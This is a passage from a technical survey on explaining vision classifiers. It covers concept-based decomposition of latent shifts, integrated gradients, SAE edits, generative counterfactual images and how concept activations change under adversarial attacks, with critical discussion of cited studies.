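Δc = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀΔh

The product VᵀΔh contains the dot product of the shift with each direction, and the inverse corrects for the overlaps between directions. The residual r is at right angles to every direction in the dictionary. The concepts therefore account for a share 1 − ‖r‖²/‖Δh‖² of the shift's squared length.

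The correction works only for concepts that are in the dictionary. For example, with the earlier directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), least squares correctly splits a shift of one unit of b into 0 of a and 1 of b. If the dictionary contains only a, least squares gives 0.6 of a and a residual of (0, 0.8), which is 64% of the shift's squared length. So when the residual is large, the amounts given for the named concepts may also be wrong, because they may include part of a missing concept.

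If there are more directions than dimensions, many different sets of amounts can rebuild the same shift exactly. Sparse coding chooses among them by minimizing

‖Δh − VΔc‖² + λ‖Δc‖₁

where the second term is the same penalty on absolute amounts that SAEs use. Suppose the dictionary also contains d = (0, 1). The shift (0.6, 0.8) is then either one unit of b or 0.6a + 0.8d. The amounts sum to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so sparse coding chooses b. The penalty also shrinks the answer: with λ = 0.2, it gives 0.9 of b instead of 1. One remedy is to run least squares again on the selected directions alone.

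With an SAE, we can instead encode both activations and subtract one list of amounts from the other. The residual is then the change in the SAE's reconstruction error, which can be a problem for small shifts. If the shift and each image's error are all 10% as long as the activation, the residual could be up to twice as long as the shift.

The last step is to multiply each concept's amount by its effect per unit on the margin. When the remaining layer is linear, that effect is the dot product of the concept direction with w_k − w_j. The residual needs the same calculation, because its length is a poor measure of its effect on the margin. With a dictionary of only stripes and mane, the large change in grass from the earlier example would end up in the residual but add nothing to the margin. Conversely, a residual of 0.1 along a direction to which the margin gives a weight of 10 would make up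 1.5% of the squared length but add 1 to the margin, more than a third of the total change.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

At an earlier layer, there are no fixed weights to multiply the changes by. The gradient of the margin at the first image gives the effect of only a tiny step, so it can be wrong for a larger change. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(u − 1), where u is the strength of a concept, and u rises from 0.5 to 2. The neuron is off at the start, so its gradient is 0 and the predicted effect is 0, but the output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at the end is 1, which multiplied by the change of 1.5 predicts an effect of 1.5, which is too large.

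Averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two points solves the problem. Here it is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. For a whole activation, the average is

ḡ = ∫₀¹ ∇m(h + αΔh) dα

where m is the margin, and Δh · ḡ equals the full change in the margin. Each concept contributes Δc_j (v_j · ḡ) and the residual contributes r · ḡ, and these contributions add up exactly. The technique is known as integrated gradients. In practice, a program computes the gradient at a few hundred points along the line and averages the results.

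De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, use integrated gradients to estimate how much a concept contributes to a class score in a single image. Their method applies to convolutional networks, in which a layer's activation is a stack of feature maps, grids with one value per image position. It has five steps:

1. Compute a pattern-based CAV, with random images as the negative examples, and average it over all positions. This gives each feature map one weight for the concept.
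2. Add up the new image's feature maps using these weights, set negative values to zero, and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. This "concept map" shows where the concept appears in the image.
3. Average the gradient of the class score along the path from an all-zero activation to the image's activation, and multiply it by the activation. This gives a contribution for every feature map and position.
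4. Discard the negative contributions and rescale the others. Their new sum is the rise in this class's score along the path, divided by the largest rise for any class.
5. Multiply each contribution by its feature map's concept weight (with negative weights set to zero and the largest set to 1) and by the concept map at that position. The sum is the concept's attribution.

In one example, a network had classified an ox as a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

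To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained small networks to recognize cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They stamped a colored square with a letter on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images, using a different letter for each class, and then tested the networks on images with the wrong letters. If accuracy stayed high, a network must have relied on the object, and if it fell, on the tag. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, most quickly for cucumbers. When the taxi tag replaced the cucumber tag, the attributions for the cucumber and the taxi tag closely tracked this change in accuracy. TCAV scores, which ignore the size of a sensitivity, stayed high for both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags.

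The network trained entirely on tagged images classified every image without a cucumber or taxi tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra tag an attribution near zero. But the method keeps only positive contributions, so its explanation can't include the real reason for the prediction, which was the absence of the other two tags.

Visual-TCAV explains a score rather than a shift because its path starts at an all-zero activation instead of the first image's activation. We could start the path at the first image's activation, but we would then have to keep the negative contributions, because a prediction can change when the old class loses support. De Santis and colleagues warn against adding the attributions of different concepts, since "car" and "wheel", for example, may both receive credit for the same activations. The method can therefore compare concepts but can't divide a change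 among them.

### Adding and removing one part

Two experiments can show what the network would have predicted if one part of the shift had been missing, which an attribution does not show. We test whether a part is sufficient by adding it alone to the first image's activation and checking whether the prediction flips. We test whether it is necessary by adding the rest of the shift without it and checking whether the prediction no longer flips.

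In the zebra and horse example, the change in stripes passes both tests. It moves the margin from −1 to 0.6 on its own, and without it the margin reaches only −0.9.

When the later layers are non-linear, we can't predict the results of such tests from the contributions. Two invented outputs show this. Each depends on two concepts, s and t, which both rise from 0 to 1.

| Output | Attribution to each concept | Result of one change alone | Result of both |
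|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s + t − 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, s + t) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The averaged gradient gives the same result for both outputs, although both changes are necessary for the first output and either change alone is sufficient for the second.

### What a fair comparison needs

If adding "stripes" flips the prediction, that is good evidence only if comparable edits rarely flip it too. One control is to add random directions of the same length. The stripes part has a length of 0.8, and the margin must rise by more than 1 to flip the prediction. In two dimensions, a random shift of that length would flip it 31% of the time, so the flip isn't very informative. In 512 dimensions, with an equally steep margin, a random shift would almost never flip it, because nearly all random directions are nearly perpendicular to the margin's gradient. Random directions are therefore an easy baseline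 to beat in a real layer. Other directions from the same dictionary, scaled to the same length, are a harder and more useful baseline.

A second control uses ordinary image pairs, such as two photographs of the same horse, or a photograph and a slightly brighter copy. These pairs also produce a latent shift, and least squares will divide it among the same concepts. If the amount of stripes often changes by 0.8 in such pairs, the same change in the pair under study means little. This control is especially important for adversarial examples, because nobody can see the supposed change.

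Testing on held-out images helps protect against choosing a concept that worked only by chance. If a researcher tries 300 concepts on one image, and each has an independent 1% chance of flipping the prediction by accident, the chance that at least one flips it is about 95%. The researcher should therefore choose the directions and concepts on one set of images and test them on another. None of these controls guarantees that an image could produce the edited activation.

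### Editing the components of a sparse autoencoder

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edit vision transformers one component at a time. They encode the activation of an image patch with an SAE, set aside the reconstruction error, change an entry in the list z, decode the new list z′, and add the error back. The edited activation is

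h + W_d(z′ − z)

so changing one entry moves the activation exactly along one column of the decoder. Adding back the error also means that an edit with z′ = z returns the original activation.

In their main classification example, they trained an SAE with 24,576 components on layer 11 of a CLIP vision transformer. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found a component that responded to blue feathers in other images. When they reduced this component, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This tests whether the component was necessary for the original prediction. The new prediction also suggests that the edit was specific to blue plumage, since general damage to the activation would have been less likely to produce a similar bird that lacks it.

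Their second example uses DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without labels, and a linear classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" component in every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other patches hardly changed. Stevens and colleagues take this as evidence that the components are independent in practice. The evidence is weaker than it seems because, if suppression means setting the component to zero, patches where it was already inactive receive no edit. Any effect on those patches could come only from the network's final layer, which mixes information between patches.

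Stevens and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that TCAV shows only correlations while their edits test causes. A TCAV sensitivity is also the effect of an imposed shift, although an infinitely small one. Unlike that shift, a full-sized edit can push later neurons across their thresholds.

Their results are qualitative, and they chose the components by hand in an interactive tool, so the examples show that such edits can work but not how often. *Module contrib.semseg*, part of their code's documentation, describes a more systematic test that automatically selects components for each class of scene element, suppresses them, and compares the accuracy measures for that class before and after.

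In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a linear layer to map a network's activations into CLIP's space, as in Text2Concept, but they train it to place each activation near both the image and the name of the predicted class. For every ImageNet class, they pick the five SAE components closest to the class name, double them or set them to zero, and measure the change in accuracy. The table shows the results for these components and for components chosen in other ways, using a vision transformer with an original accuracy of 80.3%.

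| How the five components were chosen | Change when doubled (points) | Change when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation | +3.7 | −22.8 |
| Network Dissection | +1.1 | −4.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect (matching activations to CLIP's scores for a word) | +5.0 | −27.8 |
| V-Interp (descriptions by a multimodal model) | +1.9 | −7.6 |
| MICLIP | +5.6 | −32.0 |

Removing only five of the components can therefore greatly reduce the network's accuracy. All the rows come from methods meant to find relevant components, so they don't show how much accuracy the network would lose if five random ones were removed. The small loss for Network Dissection suggests that removing five components does not by itself do great damage.

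Doubling the components is a useful check on the effect of removing them. In a CLIP model, removing the five most active neurons for each class lowered accuracy by 23.3 points, but doubling them also lowered it by 8.1 points. When opposite edits both lower accuracy, they may just be disrupting the activation. SAE components were not always more effective targets than neurons. Removing the five neurons chosen by MICLIP had almost no effect in the vision transformer, but in ResNet-50 it lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 11.0 points for removing SAE components.

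Shi and colleagues also tested the method on a set of texture images whose categories were not used in its training. CLIP's original accuracy on these images was 44.8%. Doubling MICLIP's SAE components raised accuracy by 2.0 points, and removing them lowered it by 5.0. The changes for CLIP-Dissect were nearly the same, at 1.8 and 5.0 points. The components remain relevant to new concepts, but MICLIP loses most of its advantage over the older method.

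### Minimal sets of concepts

Testing one concept at a time misses cases like ReLU(s + t − 1), where the two changes have an effect only together. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough for the network to keep its prediction when all other concepts are absent. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction when all other concepts are kept. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do.

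They apply the definitions to the concepts in a single image, but the definitions also work for the changes in a shift. For ReLU(s + t − 1), {s, t} is the only sufficient set for the rise, and undoing either s or t prevents it. For min(1, s + t), {s} and {t} are each sufficient, so we have to undo both to prevent the rise. In general, every sufficient set shares at least one concept with every overturning set, and one of their search algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds together.

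Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the prediction survives the removal of any combination of the others. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, there are too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues reduce the check to one run of the remaining layers by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail. Suppose stripes add 1 to the zebra margin, mane subtracts 1.5, and grass adds 1. With all three, the margin is 0.5 and the prediction is zebra. Stripes alone also give zebra, so they pass this check. But removing only grass lowers the margin to −0.5 and changes the prediction to horse, so stripes are not sufficient.

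The concepts are words with vectors from CLIP's text encoder, and a linear map again connects other networks to CLIP's space. There an erasure method removes the chosen concepts, and a second linear map carries the result back. The three erasure methods differ in what they preserve:

- Ortho, which Canizales and colleagues introduce, makes the smallest change that sets the activation's dot product with each erased concept vector to zero while keeping its dot products with all the others.
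- SpLiCE describes the activation as a sparse sum of concept vectors, deletes the chosen ones, and rebuilds the activation from the rest.
- LEACE uses labeled examples to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

Ortho can add one concept while erasing another. If the word vectors are the earlier directions a and b, the activation (1, 0) is one unit of a. Erasing a while holding the dot product with b at 0.6 gives (0, 0.75), which is about 0.94b − 0.56a. The activation's dot product with a is now zero, but it has gained a large amount of b, which might be the cause if the prediction changes. This is not a problem if the word vectors are readout directions, but the procedure does not establish that they are.

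SpLiCE has a different problem, because its reconstruction of an activation leaves out the residual, or reconstruction error. In VGG19 networks, this omission often changed the prediction before anyone had erased a concept, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for those networks. Stevens and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the residual back.

Canizales and colleagues studied five models (CLIP, two versions of ResNet-18 and two of VGG19) on photographs of animals and vehicles or on satellite images. They grouped images with the same outcome, such as correctly classified deer, and looked for the most common explanations in each group. For all four groups in their main results, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts generally covered more images than larger sets. For deer, "forest" was sufficient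 on its own in some images, which suggests that the network had learned to use the background.

Canizales and colleagues also split each group at random into two halves and compared the five most common explanations in each. In most cases the explanations were similar, and the researchers argue that chance could not produce such overlap among thousands of possible sets. This is a useful test on held-out images, but it shows only that the explanations are stable. If erasing a word vector disrupts a class, it will do so in both halves, whether or not the vector represents the word. When the researchers mixed different groups, single explanations covered a smaller share of the images, which is better evidence that the explanations are specific to an outcome.

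The number of explanations is also a reason for caution. For correctly classified cars in a ResNet-18, using the same erasure method, one search algorithm found an average of about 4 overturning sets per image and another found about 1,600. When so many different sets can overturn a prediction, a concept isn't necessarily the reason for the decision just because it appears in one of them. Some frequent explanations are also hard to believe. In CLIP's classification of satellite images, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the top explanations for annual crops. CLIP may use something that overlaps with these word vectors, but erasing them doesn't show whether it has anything to do with fairies or coal.

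## Can a latent shift be turned into a picture of what changed?

We can't view an edited activation as an image, because there may be no image that produces it. We can avoid this problem with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Most small changes to the code give another plausible image, so we can change the code until a classifier's prediction changes, then compare the new image with the original. Researchers call the new image a counterfactual because it shows how the original could have differed to get a different prediction.

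The code belongs to the generator's latent space, not to the classifier's. If D is the generator, the codes z and z′ give two images, and the shift between them in the classifier is

Δh = f(D(z′)) − f(D(z))

This is an induced shift, and the two pictures show everything that changed, including changes that the classifier ignores.

### Following the classifier's gradient

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, applied the idea to chest X-rays. Their generator is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses an image into a code and a decoder D rebuilds the image from it. They train the autoencoder separately from the classifier, so the method works with any existing classifier that has gradients. With F(x) as the classifier's prediction for one disease, the algorithm is:

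1. Encode the X-ray: z = E(x).
2. Compute how the prediction for the rebuilt image changes with each entry of the code, ∂F(D(z))/∂z.
3. Move the code along this gradient: z_λ = z + λ ∂F(D(z))/∂z.
4. Decode the result, x_λ = D(z_λ), for a range of values of λ, and join the images into a short video.

A search sets the range of λ so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. Cohen and colleagues found that diseases were easiest to see when the video showed them disappearing.

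The decoder matters because following the gradient in the pixels themselves would be an ordinary adversarial attack, with changes too faint to see. For a small λ, Latent Shift instead changes the image by about

λ J Jᵀ ∇ₓF

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes any change that the decoder can't produce, but it also exaggerates the changes that the decoder produces easily. Suppose the prediction depends equally on two patterns of pixels, each controlled by its own entry of the code, and the first pattern responds to its entry twice as strongly as the second. The first pattern will then change four times as much in the picture.

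The size of the code also affects the result. With a large code, the changes were spotty and didn't clearly alter the disease. A smaller code made the heart grow or shrink when used with a classifier for enlarged hearts. If the code was too small, though, the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers. Larger codes gave changes that overlapped more with the areas experts had marked, even though the videos looked worse, so this overlap is a doubtful measure of quality.

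Two radiologists then judged 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, once with standard heat maps and once with Latent Shift. On a five-point scale, Latent Shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15, a small but statistically significant increase. Their confidence in wrong predictions should have fallen but rose by 0.04, which could be chance. From the videos, one radiologist believed that the classifier was using the chest tube to recognize a collapsed lung. That would be a shortcut, since patients often have the tube because doctors have already treated the condition.

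### Training the generator with the classifier

A separately trained generator may never learn to draw the details that a classifier uses. StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style* (2021), therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training. It uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. StylEx adds an encoder, and the generator rebuilds each image from the encoder's code and the classifier's output. An extra loss penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and rebuilt images.

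The generator converts its input into a long list of "style coordinates", many of which control a single visible property. A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that matter to the classifier:

1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to class y.
2. Raise and lower each style coordinate in every image, and record the change in the score for y. Ignore a coordinate if both directions raise the average score.
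3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the images whose score this edit raised by more than a threshold, and repeat with the rest.

The search stops when it has enough coordinates or no images remain. Each edit changes one coordinate, so a viewer can see the candidate reasons separately, whereas Latent Shift shows them all at once.

In the first user study, people watched two animations of one coordinate and then picked the same coordinate from two new animations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares their accuracy with results for coordinates that an earlier method chose from an ordinary StyleGAN2. It also shows how often editing up to ten AttFind coordinates changed the prediction when the generator was trained with and without the classifier.

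| Classifier | Users correct, earlier method | Users correct, StylEx | Predictions changed, ordinary training | Predictions changed, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | not tested | not tested | 18.9% | 66.7% |
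| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 0% | 100% |

In a second study, other people described single coordinates in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top coordinate. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from the earlier method.

The user studies show that people see the same change and can name it, and the flip rates show that the classifier responds to the edited image. But the classifier may not be responding to the part people noticed. This uncertainty matters most for the retina, where training with the classifier made the greatest difference but there was no user study. A generator could, in principle, satisfy the extra loss with patterns too faint to see. *Explaining in Style* offers some reassurance, since the top coordinates for the retina matched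 known signs of the disease.

### What diffusion models have added

Since then, much of the work has moved to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026), which introduces a diffusion-based method, attributes these models' success to how well they capture what real images look like. DiME, the first method to use them for counterfactuals, steers the steps with the gradient of the classifier's score for the desired class. This is slow because the classifier needs a clean image, which has to be produced at every step.

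FastDiME saves time by estimating the clean image in one step:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Here xₜ is the noisy image, ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At ᾱₜ = 0.01, an error in ε̂ becomes about ten times as large in x̂₀. *FiRe* points out that such errors can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

A diffusion model alone does not keep adversarial changes out of the picture. ACE starts with an adversarial attack and filters its gradients by adding noise to the image and then removing it. *DocVCE* (2025), which extends diffusion counterfactuals to images of documents, describes two other filters. One takes the gradient of a second classifier trained to resist attacks and projects it onto a cone around the gradient of the classifier under study. The other keeps only the parts of the gradient that pass a consensus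 test. Projecting onto the cone makes the pictures easier to read, but they then partly reflect what the second classifier has learned.

The newest methods mainly make the edits smaller and more controlled. *MaskDiME* (2026) needs no extra training and uses the classifier's gradients to confine the changes to selected regions. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues let the user switch named concepts on or off while the model generates the image. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they report that their method flips predictions at least as often as methods that need a separate classifier for noisy images, and that its results stay closer to the original. Their edits respect correlations between features, which keeps the faces plausible but may add changes that weren't needed to flip the prediction.

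Today's methods can produce realistic pictures with small edits that change a model's prediction. But according to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), researchers have mostly evaluated how small the edits are and how good the images look. A picture could do well on both measures and still suggest the wrong reason for the model's decision.

### A direction for each word

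With most of these methods, the viewer has to name the change. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) collected names systematically, using BigGAN, a GAN they had trained on 365 kinds of scene. Because a random direction in its latent space tends to alter many things at once, they searched for unit-length directions that changed the activation of a chosen generator layer as little as possible, and made directions for different layers perpendicular to each other. They found 20 directions for each of 64 random latent codes, 1,280 in all.

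They generated a before-and-after pair of images for every direction in each of four settings: a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market). Crowdworkers described the changes in ordinary sentences, such as "The street is more lively and vibrant with more people." The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

To get from sentences to single words, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building". They then solved

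minimize ‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

Each row of D is a direction that somebody described, W has a 1 wherever a description contains a word, and each row of E is the direction for one word. As with the pattern-based CAV, the regression predicts vectors from labels, but it fits all the words together, so it can separate "snow" from "cold" if some descriptions mention only one of them, which a difference of means cannot do. The chosen penalty, λ = 100, weakens this advantage for rare words, whose directions are close to a plain average of the directions people used them for.

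To test the vocabulary, the researchers showed people an image and four altered versions, and asked which version matched a given word. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. People were right 66% of the time for new images of the same kind of scene, but only 39% when the direction came from a different kind of scene. The researchers describe the 39% as a majority, but it is less than half. For combinations of two words, people were right 44% of the time. Among the most frequent words, they recognized 79% of attributes, mostly colors and light, compared with 64% of objects and 47% of changes in geometry. The drop between kinds of scene resembles the one that Sonthalia and colleagues found in vision encoders.

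None of this work involved a classifier, but the vocabulary could help us study one. If we move many codes along the "snow" direction, generate the images and average the shifts they induce in the classifier's latent space, we get an estimate of the classifier's own direction for snow.

### From a generated patch to a real photograph

A named change in a generated picture is only a hypothesis about the classifier. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, tested such hypotheses with real objects. They altered activations inside BigGAN to produce a patch that made a ResNet-50 predict a different class when the patch was inserted into photographs of one class. The same patch had to work across many source photographs, positions and distortions, and a penalty discouraged fine-grained patterns. These conditions favor changes a person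 can describe.

For example, the patches that turned bees into flies contained colored circles. The researchers thought these resembled traffic lights, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The ResNet-50 classified the original as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered image as a fly with 97% confidence. Similarly, generated patches suggested that adding a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as African. Images optimized only to maximize the network's score for "African elephant" did not suggest this, probably because the two kinds of elephant share so many features.

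Casper and colleagues selected these successes. For each pair of classes, they show the 6 source photographs out of 50 for which pasting worked best, and for most pairs they allowed up to ten natural patches. They call the evaluation a proof of concept and give no overall success rate for pasting. In a separate baseline, pasting natural images of the target class into random photographs gave an average confidence in that class of only 0.24%, so pasting in an arbitrary object usually has little effect. But those classes were random, whereas bees and flies are related and so easier to confuse.

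*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) replaces human judgment with an automatic search for natural images whose activations resemble those of the generated patches. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) counts nine earlier successful pasting attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and the automatic search found ten natural patches for each. The associations are therefore less likely to have depended on one person's imagination, but reproducing known successes doesn't show how many new suggestions would fail.

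### Does the picture show the classifier or the generator?

The main objection to all these methods is that the generator's own limits and biases affect the picture. It may be unable to draw the features the classifier uses, as happened with the retina, where the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes. It may also change several things together because they occurred together in its training data. If most of the striped animals in that data stood in tall grass, moving the code toward "zebra" would add both stripes and grass. The grass might be the most obvious change in the picture even if it had no effect on the classifier's margin, as in the earlier toy example.

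A first check, before making any change, is to compare the classifier's output on the original image with its output on the rebuilt one. If the outputs differ, rebuilding the image has already changed something the classifier responds to. StylEx reduces this difference during training, but with a separately trained autoencoder, the difference has to be measured for every image.

We can also keep the generator fixed and replace the classifier. Cohen and colleagues used the same autoencoder with several chest X-ray classifiers. For a prediction of an enlarged heart, the pictures for one classifier changed mainly on one side of the heart, while those for another changed on both sides. They also randomized the classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. The areas highlighted by Latent Shift stopped resembling the original result sooner than those highlighted by three standard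 methods. The pictures therefore depend on the classifier and not only on the generator, but some of the changes could still come from the generator.

Finding those requires changing one property at a time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use a generator with a concept bottleneck, an inner layer in which each named concept has one entry for "present" and one for "absent". Swapping the two entries switches the concept on or off. This let them compare random noise in the code with deliberate concept edits, using the same generator and classifiers. They tested 15 concepts on birds and 18 on RIVAL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes. The table gives results for an ordinary ResNet-50.

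| Images | Change | Average number of concepts switched | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Noise of size 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% |
| Birds | One concept edited | 1 | 42.7% |
| Birds | Noise of size 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% |
| Birds | Two concepts edited | 2 | 58.4% |
| RIVAL-10 | Noise of size 0.8 | 8.36 | 0.02% |
| RIVAL-10 | Five concepts edited | 5 | 0.72% |
| RIVAL-10 | Ten concepts edited | 10 | 6.22% |

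For birds, the larger noise switched about two concepts on average but changed far more predictions than editing two concepts did. Something outside the concept list may have influenced the classifier, although noise can also weaken a concept without switching it, or switch influential concepts more often. In RIVAL-10, noise switched more than eight of the 18 concepts and almost never changed the prediction. The number of concepts that change between two generated pictures is therefore a poor guide to what the classifier uses.

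Zhang and colleagues studied the stability of classifiers, not counterfactual pictures, and used only generated images on which their two types of classifier agreed. But their design suggests a direct test of the objection. We could take a counterfactual that changes several concepts, edit each concept separately, and see which edits change the margin. We could also keep only the noisy images in which no named concept switched. If the predictions for those images still changed, a list of named concepts would be an incomplete explanation.

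Concept edits are also made through the generator, so adding "blue wings" might also change the shape of the bird. Testing the suspected property in real photographs avoids this problem, as Casper and colleagues did by pasting in a traffic light. But a pasted object covers part of the picture and may look out of place, so unrelated objects of the same size make a good control. For the suspected chest tube, a better test would be to compare the classifier's scores on X-rays of similar collapsed lungs with and without a tube.

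## Which concepts change when a small perturbation flips a prediction?

Unlike a counterfactual image, an adversarial example looks the same before and after the attack, so we have to read any change of concept from the activations. In the cases researchers have examined, concepts tied to the original class usually weaken, concepts tied to the new class strengthen, and concepts shared by both classes stay roughly the same. The evidence comes from a handful of networks, and most studies describe the latent shift without testing which part of it flips the prediction.

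### Detectors for objects that aren't there

The simplest method is to follow single units (feature maps, in a convolutional network) whose meaning we already know. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* does this for VGG16, trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, the researchers ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers removed only those four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%).

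They then used the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack to make the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen class, instead of working within a fixed limit. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas responded more in parts of the picture that contained no such things. Across 1,000 attacked images with various target classes, the units most important to the original and target classes changed most.

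This is good evidence because the ranking came from removing units, not from the attacks. But a unit with large activations could rank highly on both measures, because removing it or disturbing the image in any way would change its activation a lot. The experiment also didn't include the most direct test, restoring the snow unit in the attacked image to see whether the prediction changes back.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) reports the same pattern in ResNet-152. The researchers labeled the network's units with Network Dissection and measured how much PGD changed the area where each unit was strongly active. In most of their tests, the units that changed most matched labeled concepts significantly better than randomly chosen units from the same layer, and this link was stronger in deep layers. Comparing with random units controls for the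 choice of units but not for the perturbation, because ordinary noise might disturb the same units.

In one of the researchers' examples, an attack changed the prediction from "table lamp" to "studio couch", and a unit for orange in an early layer responded less, which they connect with the color of lamplight. In another, the prediction changed from "airliner" to "seashore", and a unit for blue responded about as strongly as before, presumably because both sky and sea are blue. In the last block of layers, the units for lamps and airplanes responded less, and those for sofas and beaches responded more.

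Another experiment suggests that weakening the old class may not be enough to flip the prediction. The researchers restricted an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" to the image region that mattered most for "flatworm". The attack then needed a much larger perturbation, with a maximum of 1.2 instead of 0.25. They conclude that it also has to strengthen the evidence for a knot, which depends on a different region. This is plausible, but any restriction makes an attack harder, so a fair comparison would restrict it to another region of the same size.

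A unit can change a lot without contributing to the flip. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) examines an attack that made a network for handwritten digits classify a 0 as a 9. In four units of one layer, the change matched the usual difference between 0s and 9s. At least three other units also changed strongly but seemed to have no effect on the choice between the two digits. These units are probably a real example of what happened with the grass in the earlier toy example, which dominated the shift but left the margin unchanged.

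### From lemon to tomato

Linear probes can follow concepts that no single unit represents. In one small experiment, researchers built a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable on CLIP's vision encoder. They labeled the images for color, shape and background and trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer. Then they attacked a photograph of a lemon in small steps and tracked the probe readings.

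When the perturbation flipped the prediction from lemon to tomato, the reading for "ovaloid" faded in layer 11, the last layer, and the reading for "sphere" rose. The reading for "sphere" did not change in layers 0 and 6. When the target was banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the reading for "yellow" stayed the same in all three layers. When the prediction flipped from tomato to lemon, the reading for "sphere" disappeared in layer 11.

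These readings fit the pattern from single units, but they are preliminary and come from single cases. The researchers were not confident that the probes measured the intended concepts. The probe for "sphere" worked better in later layers even on ordinary images, so its steady reading in layer 0 may only mean that it detects little there. The labels also overlap with the classes. If nearly all tomatoes carry the label "sphere", a probe can learn to detect tomatoes instead of spheres. It would then respond in the last layer to any shift toward "tomato", whether or not the network represents a rounder shape. We could test for this by training the probe without tomatoes and checking whether it still responds when the prediction flips from "lemon" to "tomato".

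The attack must affect the early layers even though the readings there are steady. All the information that later layers receive about the image passes through layer 6, so the activation there must already contain the change that flips the prediction. That change must lie mostly in directions that the "sphere" probe doesn't measure.

### How the shift grows from layer to layer

Mikriukov and colleagues made the first detailed study of how attacks affect latent directions rather than single units. They used five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They took 50 images from each of eight classes (taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana). For each network, they used three attack methods to push the prediction for each image toward each of the seven other classes. Across all five networks,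 this produced 42,000 attacked images.

The three methods were PGD, C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to PGD. The researchers also pasted a ready-made adversarial patch for "banana" into all 400 original images. The patch is visible, so it is not a small perturbation, but it is a useful comparison.

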